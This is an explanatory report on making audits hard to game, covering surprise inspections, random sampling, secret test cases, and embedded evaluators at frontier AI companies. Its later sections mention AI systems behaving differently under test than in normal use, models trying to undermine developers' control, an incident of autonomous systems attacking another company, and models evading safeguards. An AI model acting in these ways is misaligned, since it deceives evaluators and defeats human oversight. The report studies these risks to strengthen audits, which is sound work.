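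Auditors can make faking harder by arriving without warning, choosing their own samples, keeping test questions secret, and testing the product as well as reading documents. These methods help an auditor find problems, but they don't make an auditor who depends on the audited company willing to report them. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally made them willing to report what they found.

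### Visits without warning

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals. Of those admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 people admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

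The overall effect is small and its confidence interval (0.01 to 0.22 points) barely excludes zero. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, 99.5% of the shuffles produced a smaller drop. Hospitals also admitted similar numbers of patients with similar illnesses in both periods, so they don't seem to have turned away the sickest patients.

Infections and the study's other safety measures did not change significantly. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers think staff were simply more vigilant while someone was watching. The Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections* reports that Barnett compared the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer.

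Hospital care seems to improve while inspectors are in the building, but the improvement disappears when they leave, so inspectors see slightly better care than most patients get. Although a surprise visit prevents weeks of rehearsal, people can still react to the visitor. A supplier's engineers can work more carefully once an auditor arrives, but they can't change how carefully they worked months earlier. An unannounced auditor therefore learns most from evidence that existed before the visit.

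Unannounced visits can also be easy to predict. American nursing homes get a surprise inspection about once a year, and 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes put less effort into staffing and care just after an inspection and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was lower. In the paper's model, the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year, and making the timing unpredictable would save about 10% more without extra inspections. The regulator would know 2.7% less about each home in an average week, because the gaps between visits would vary. Suppliers can similarly anticipate ISO's yearly surveillance visits.

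A random schedule also has to stay secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports to an auditor in 12 rounds. If the company knew which rounds the auditor had picked at random, it could be honest in those and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Keeping the picks secret removed that advantage. The simulation uses invented data and fixed behaviour, so it tests the logic of a schedule and can't show how real companies respond.

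A breast implant scandal showed the European Union that announced audits can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* explains that the fraud went unnoticed until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and the notified bodies always announced their audits. It adds that an unusually high rate of early ruptures led to an investigation.

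The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the audits and assessments performed by notified bodies* (2013) then advised notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least every third year, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors should spend a day or more on site, take a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, and test it if necessary. The manufacturer pays. Where auditors need a visa, the contract should include an undated letter of invitation, presumably because asking for one later would alert the manufacturer to the visit.

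The reform addressed both of PIP's advantages, so the case can't show how much surprise would have achieved without laboratory tests. A Danish trial gives some reason to doubt that surprise alone would have achieved much. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly assigned 12 hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors judged the requirement fully met in 96.0% of checks in the surprise group and 96.5% in the announced group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that surprise exposed more than about 2.5 percentage points of extra problems.

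However, the hospitals knew that the results would stay private and couldn't affect their accreditation, so those that knew their audit date in advance had little reason to rehearse. A supplier that could lose a contract has much more reason. Ehlers and colleagues' trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when nobody gains by preparing, but it doesn't show how much surprise adds to a certification audit. Australia has required short-notice accreditation visits at its hospitals since July 2023, which could help answer that question. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence on the effects is still limited.

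Announced visits can also find serious problems. The US Food and Drug Administration said in May 2025 that it would make more surprise inspections abroad because foreign factories often had weeks to prepare. Its inspectors had still found serious deficiencies at those factories more than twice as often as at American ones, most of which get no warning.

A surprise audit can waste the auditor's time if the people who know the answers are away, which is why the FDA still announces some domestic inspections. A software company whose engineers work from home has no factory floor to walk into, so the auditor might instead email at nine in the morning and ask for six harm assessments by noon.

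### Letting the auditor pick the sample

The auditor should choose which records to check, because a sample picked by the supplier may include no defective ones. If 10% of the supplier's records are defective, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one.

| Share of records that are defective | Chance that a random 20 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
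|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

The table assumes that the supplier has many records. With only 12 releases a year, the auditor can read all the assessments.

Random sampling can make a pass much more informative. Suppose 1% of a sound supplier's records are defective and 10% of an unsound supplier's are, and a supplier passes only if 20 randomly chosen records are all clean. About 82% of sound suppliers and 12% of unsound ones would pass, a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If suppliers chose the records themselves and could all find 20 clean ones, every supplier would pass and the ratio would be 1.

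One drawback is that 18% of sound suppliers fail because of a stray bad record. If the auditor tolerated one defect, 98% of sound suppliers would pass, but so would 39% of unsound ones, and the ratio of the two pass rates would drop to 2.5. With a bigger sample, fewer sound suppliers would fail and fewer unsound ones would pass, but someone would have to pay for the extra audit days.

Auditors can pick people and places in the same way. A consultant can easily coach a quality manager and three engineers, but if the auditor might interview any of 60 engineers, the consultant has to coach them all, which starts to resemble training. The European Commission's recommendation also lets auditors visit an important subcontractor instead of the manufacturer, so preparing only the head office may not be enough.

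All this depends on a complete list to draw from. An auditor who picks at random from the supplier's folder of harm assessments will never pick a release that has no assessment. The log of software changes or the bank's own record of updates is a better source, because nobody compiled either one for the audit.

An experienced auditor may object that, with a random draw, half the visit goes to trivial updates. If customer complaints point to a group of records and 30% of them are defective, a sample of 20 from that group will almost certainly include a defective one. The European Commission's recommendation also relies on judgement about where to look. Under it, auditors making a surprise visit to check a quality system should examine at least two critical processes, one likely to have gone wrong and one especially important for safety.

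Companies can learn what auditors tend to look at. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that responds to an audit by letting failures shift to the categories auditors check less. Its test results are preliminary, but the worry is reasonable. It suggests that auditors should follow their suspicions for part of the visit and check randomly chosen items for the rest.

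### Secret questions and published criteria

The auditor has to run applications through the loan tool to find out whether it treats applicants fairly. The result may mean little if the supplier knows in advance which applications the auditor will use.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The auditor checks whether a system's answers treat two groups equally and whether they are believable for a system doing its job. The second check requires some prior knowledge, such as a set of cases with known correct answers. If the company has the same knowledge, it can always give answers that pass both checks, whatever its real system does. If the auditor keeps the cases private, altered answers may contradict them. A public test set is therefore a poor basis for an audit, even if it is useful for research.

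A little dishonesty can change an audit's result. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) consider an audit that compares how often a system approves members of two groups. With 400 test cases split equally between the groups, a company whose approval gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by misreporting only two answers.

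They propose hiding the audited cases in a much larger pool. The auditor and the company agree on the pool, and the company commits to an answer for every case in it. The auditor then draws a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using a form of encryption that prevents the company from seeing which ones. To pass reliably, the company has to look fair across the whole pool. If it does so by misreporting, it must alter many more answers, and each altered answer might contradict one the auditor already knows the system gives ordinary users.

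The company also gets some protection, because the auditor learns nothing about the rest of the pool. Computing each answer takes only about 28 milliseconds for a 128-megabyte database.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, assuming a company that hides half of its unfairness. Hiding the test cases often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. But in the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, and the chance of catching the company stayed very low even when the auditor knew the right answer to 50 cases. The formulas also give a number of altered answers that is enough to pass reliably, and a company that passed with fewer would be harder to catch.

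Secrecy causes problems for honest suppliers. A supplier that wants to build a fair loan tool needs to know what the auditor means by fair, and one that fails the audit needs to know what to fix. The auditor can solve most of this problem by publishing its criteria and keeping only the test questions secret. For example, it might announce that approval rates for men and women with similar finances may differ by at most two percentage points, and explain exactly how it calculates the difference, without revealing the loan applications it will use. A supplier can then prepare by making its tool meet the criterion, which is what the bank wants.

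Suppliers that get different questions may still face tests of different difficulty, and a supplier can't challenge a badly written question that it has never seen. An independent reviewer could look at disputed questions, and the auditor could publish questions once it stops using them. Writing new questions for every round costs money, and small suppliers will notice the higher audit fees.

Published criteria can also become a target. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines platforms that regulators judge by an automatic classifier's harm ratings of the posts recommended to children. Two posts may express the same hatred in different words and get different ratings, so a platform's score could improve even though children see just as much hatred as before.

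Burnat and Davidson would keep the criteria public but change the scoring. The auditor publishes groups of posts that mean the same thing, and every post gets the highest rating of any post in its group, so a platform gains nothing by rewording posts. In one of their examples, a platform with an average score of 0.20 under this scoring can show harmful posts in at most about 24% of its recommendations. When each post keeps its own rating, the same calculation gives an uninformative ceiling of 200%.

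The guarantee depends on putting the right posts in each group, and Burnat and Davidson tested it on artificial data. But an auditor could adapt the idea to loans by describing the same applicant's job in several equivalent ways and scoring the tool on its worst result.

### Testing the product and checking the logs

Medical device auditors can cut open an implant, and the equivalent for an AI system is to run new tests, chosen by the auditor, on the version that customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that similar pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed. These cases show that outsiders can find problems a developer missed or left unfixed, but not how many the outsiders missed.

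The auditor also has to make sure that the system being tested is the one customers use. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that shows the auditor one model and gives its customers another. Larger audits and stricter limits reduce the scope for this deception but don't eliminate it. Under the European Commission's recommendation for medical devices, auditors who can't take samples at the factory should get them from the market or test a device where a customer has installed it. For the loan tool, the auditor could similarly send test applications through the bank's own installation, on a date the supplier doesn't know, and compare the answers with those from the official audit. This needs the bank's cooperation, which the bank has good reason to give.

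An AI system can itself behave differently under test than in normal use, as *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) discusses. This is another reason to make tests resemble ordinary work.

Only the supplier can measure some outcomes, so the auditor has to check what it reports. Suppose the supplier reports a 40% error rate for a difficult category of application when the true rate is 45%. In a report based on 1,000 cases, chance would explain a gap of only about three percentage points, so an auditor who knew the true rate would question the figure. With 100 cases, chance could explain nearly ten points, and the same five-point gap would pass. Burnat and Davidson therefore included an auditor in their simulation of repeated audits who rejects any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Another of their auditors checks every later report after finding one suspicious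 gap. That rule addresses a different problem, and it never took effect against a company that knew the regular audit dates and behaved well on them.

Auditors can also compare records that should agree. The European Commission's recommendation asks notified bodies to check whether the amount of crucial raw material a manufacturer bought or produced fits the number of finished products. PIP would have had trouble passing this check, because filling all its implants with medical-grade silicone would have required far more of it than the company had.

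For an AI supplier, the auditor could compare the incident log with reports from outside the company. If the bank complained about 14 faulty decisions last year and the supplier's log contains nine of them, the auditor should ask what happened to the other five. The auditor could also compare the log with what the supplier told its regulator. If the log contains 11 serious incidents and the supplier reported only three, it should explain the difference, though there may be a good reason, such as different definitions of "serious".

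In these comparisons, the auditor should look for incidents missing from a supplier's log, which is why the outside reports are so useful. The auditor should not favor the supplier with the shortest log, because a supplier that encourages its engineers to report problems will have a longer one.

Auditors still need documents alongside outcome tests, because a test covers only one version of the tool and the harms the auditor thought of. Results can also depend on things the supplier doesn't control, such as the quality of the data a bank feeds into the tool.

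The work needed to repeat a test varies greatly with the kind of harm. An auditor could easily retest the loan tool after every major update. Testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus takes months of work with biologists, which would be hard to repeat that often. For that kind of harm, the auditor would have to rely more on the developer's own tests and on whatever records and systems the developer lets outsiders see.

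## Audits with deep access to frontier AI companies

Much of the evidence about dangers like that stays inside the company. A public health agency can read a developer's announcement that its new model gives no real help with viruses, but not the raw test results or the staff's arguments about what they mean. The agency also may not know about a stronger model that the company uses but hasn't released. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, is the fullest current plan for letting outsiders examine such evidence and unreleased models.

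The plan applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, the models that only its staff use, and how managers decide whether a model is safe enough. Someone who tests only the released model might correctly find it harmless but miss risks elsewhere in the company.

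Several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea. But the paper openly states that current audits are far from what it proposes.

### What a coached company could hide at each level

The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which outsiders can use to see how much an auditor had to take on trust. A developer could prepare thoroughly for its audit and still have been careless about virology.

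AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly cover only a particular system. If they test the released model themselves, they can find that its filter is weak even if the company has coached its staff. But the company could show them a well-filtered model and never mention the stronger one that its own researchers use.

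The paper proposes AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. The audit would now include the internal model. To hide it, the developer would have to leave it off every list the auditors see and make sure nobody mentions it in an interview. That is harder than preparing one set of test results, but a company that chooses the documents and the interviewees might manage it.

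At AAL-3, auditors check more claims directly. They might, for example, compare the list of models with records of the developer's computing use and ask about any large job that the list doesn't explain. To hide a model, the developer would then have to falsify the computing records too, and more people would have to keep the secret.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, so cosmetic preparation would no longer work. The developer could still be honestly mistaken. If its biologists overlooked a way in which the model helps an amateur, the model would be as dangerous as if the developer had hidden the problem, even though its records were complete and its answers truthful.

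*Frontier AI Auditing* says that the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and early trials. These levels are difficult because auditors need a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing to show that no hidden model exists, and the company has to reveal secrets that competitors and spies want. The paper suggests letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site, or having an AI system summarise what they may not see, though somebody then has to check the summaries.

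### Rules for the auditors

The paper also warns that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. To prevent this, it recommends letting auditors choose their own methods and measures, and widen the audit when they find something odd. It also recommends protecting the audit criteria against gaming. Companies can't easily rehearse for questions that nobody has chosen yet, but two auditors with this much freedom may reach different conclusions about the same company.

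An ISO certificate lasts three years, but according to the paper, a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Each audit finding should therefore list its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. For example, if the auditors' conclusion about viruses depends on a filter, it expires when the company replaces the filter. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

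To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the paper proposes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. It doesn't settle who should pay auditors, but calls for urgent work on alternatives that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The central fund in Gujarat is one such alternative.

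Policymakers would also create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would need funding from a source other than the auditors it checks, to avoid the weakness of ISO's accreditation bodies.

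### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only this version misses what the model does during internal use at the company, and whether the company's own monitoring works. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating AI models, says the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

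In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what the company calls employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

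Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier to do without Anthropic's money. The consultancy Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, is in a different position. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

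OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
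|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, then two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, and nothing public about models used only internally |
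| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of funding. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

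Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do useful work for OpenAI's researchers, but the public health agency should give Goodfire's findings less weight as independent evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to, and that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's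 internal Slack messages.

A company that picks the interviewees can coach them or choose people who know the official answer. Slack messages are also valuable because staff don't write them for an auditor. If an employee had complained that the virology tests were a formality, the complaint might exist only on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

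Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip presented as fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so readers at least know there is a gap.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

By early December 2026, none of OpenAI's embedded assessors had had time to finish. METR had already published a review of Anthropic that shows what outsiders can learn when an assessor explains its judgement, although METR did that review under an earlier agreement with less access.

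In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. It divided the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

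Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

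From a pass alone, the public health agency would have learned only that METR agreed. With the reasons, it can also judge how long the agreement is likely to last. As a crude simplification, suppose a catastrophe requires an AI model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned, and to get past the safeguards. The company puts the chance of each at 10%, while a reviewer puts them at 1%, 20% and 50%. Both get an overall risk of 0.1% and would give the same verdict.

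| | Capable | Misaligned | Gets past the safeguards | Overall risk | Overall risk once models are certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

These numbers are made up and don't come from METR or Anthropic, but they show why the reviewers' reasons matter so much when capabilities rise quickly. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the agency should reassess it whenever a much stronger model appears.

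The doubt about Anthropic's methods concerns the likelihood ratio. If the methods produce a low risk estimate 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, the ratio is only about 1.4. The agency should then hardly change its mind when Anthropic reports a low risk, even if the report is honest.

Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A well-prepared report can easily make monitoring look stronger than it is without including any false statements. The agreement allowed Anthropic to block the review or remove any part of it, but Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

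METR's work on a second section of the risk report shows how much information a pass or fail can leave out when a result is close to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August account of how much AI speeds up its research with the version METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

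If an audit sets a limit of two, a company at 1.97 passes, and outsiders see the same result as for a company at 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives more detail than a pass or fail. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

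In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR thinks it is too early for audits that simply confirm or reject a company's claims, because those claims are still too vague. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but could judge the reasoning for themselves. They could also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly, which they couldn't do from a verdict alone.

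A long report is easier to misread than a certificate. A company can quote only the sentence in which METR agrees with it, and a busy buyer may not read the rest.

### Sympathy with the company

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and some staff he interviewed thought that the supervisors who dealt directly with banks were too deferential to them. One described seeing this set in within three weeks. These were insiders' opinions after a crisis, so they can't show how common such deference was.

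*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has better data on a related question. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as the state supervisors. The banks didn't choose their examiners, so the difference must lie largely with the supervisors. The study shows that supervisors with the same rules can differ greatly in strictness, but it doesn't test what happens when examiners stay for years. In the supply-chain audits described earlier, teams with a returning auditor reported fewer violations.

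METR's staff may sympathise with AI companies from the start. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these METR staff would have a conflict of interest under the rules for accountants.

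METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against capture, but METR wrote it before getting employee-like access. Rotating the team or sending people from several organisations would help, though rotation would lose some knowledge. Transluce's staff probably won't become too fond of OpenAI in six weeks, but they may leave before they know which questions to ask. Publishing the evidence seems to be better protection, because readers can then notice when a conclusion is more favourable to the company than the evidence supports.

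### Access that the company can withdraw

Unlike a bank, which can't ask its government examiners to leave, Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges concludes that METR therefore has no real authority over the company. Altman's pledge shows that a company can also reduce voluntary access before it begins. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but neither the accord nor the companies' own announcements make the current arrangements permanent.

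Expelling METR would embarrass the company. The public health agency would also learn something from the expulsion, much as a bank does when a supplier suddenly refuses to send its audit report. But the agency wouldn't see a threat that was never carried out, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access might soften a sentence without being asked.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As signed, neither law requires an independent audit. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required one every year.

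The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but not to hire an auditor. (Its rules on conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, are separate.) A voluntary code of practice under the Act asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Of these arrangements, this is the closest to a bank examiner's power, but the Commission decides when to use it, and regular examinations are not required.

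### Evidence that readers can't see

In November, METR published the results of a study for which it had much deeper access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

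This is a reasonable motive, since the study concerned how fast a company can improve its models, and publishing the method could make the danger worse. But a company that wanted to hide bad news could give the same explanation. For the redacted parts, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, as they would with a certificate.

Outsiders do know more about what is missing from the public reports. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted information. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though someone has to judge whether the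 information is confidential or only unfavourable.

Transluce plans to give a board committee the full text, which helps with that judgement because the committee can compare the two versions. An independent regulator would be better suited to make the comparison, because a board is responsible for the company being audited.

### Too few evaluators for every supplier

Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years of work. The same effort at each of 5,000 ordinary AI suppliers would take 10,000 person-years from auditors who are already scarce. The bank's supplier could never afford such an audit, and a loan tool doesn't justify one.

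*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits only for developers of frontier models, and argues that these audits benefit every company that builds on those models. These developers are few enough for such audits to be practical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

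An audit of the underlying model still doesn't show whether the supplier's engineers assess harms before they update the loan tool. The bank needs other evidence, such as the randomly chosen records and secret test applications described earlier. The supplier's auditor could, however, borrow METR's way of reporting by writing two pages on what the auditor saw, what the supplier declined to show, why the auditor was satisfied and what would change that opinion. This would take perhaps an afternoon.
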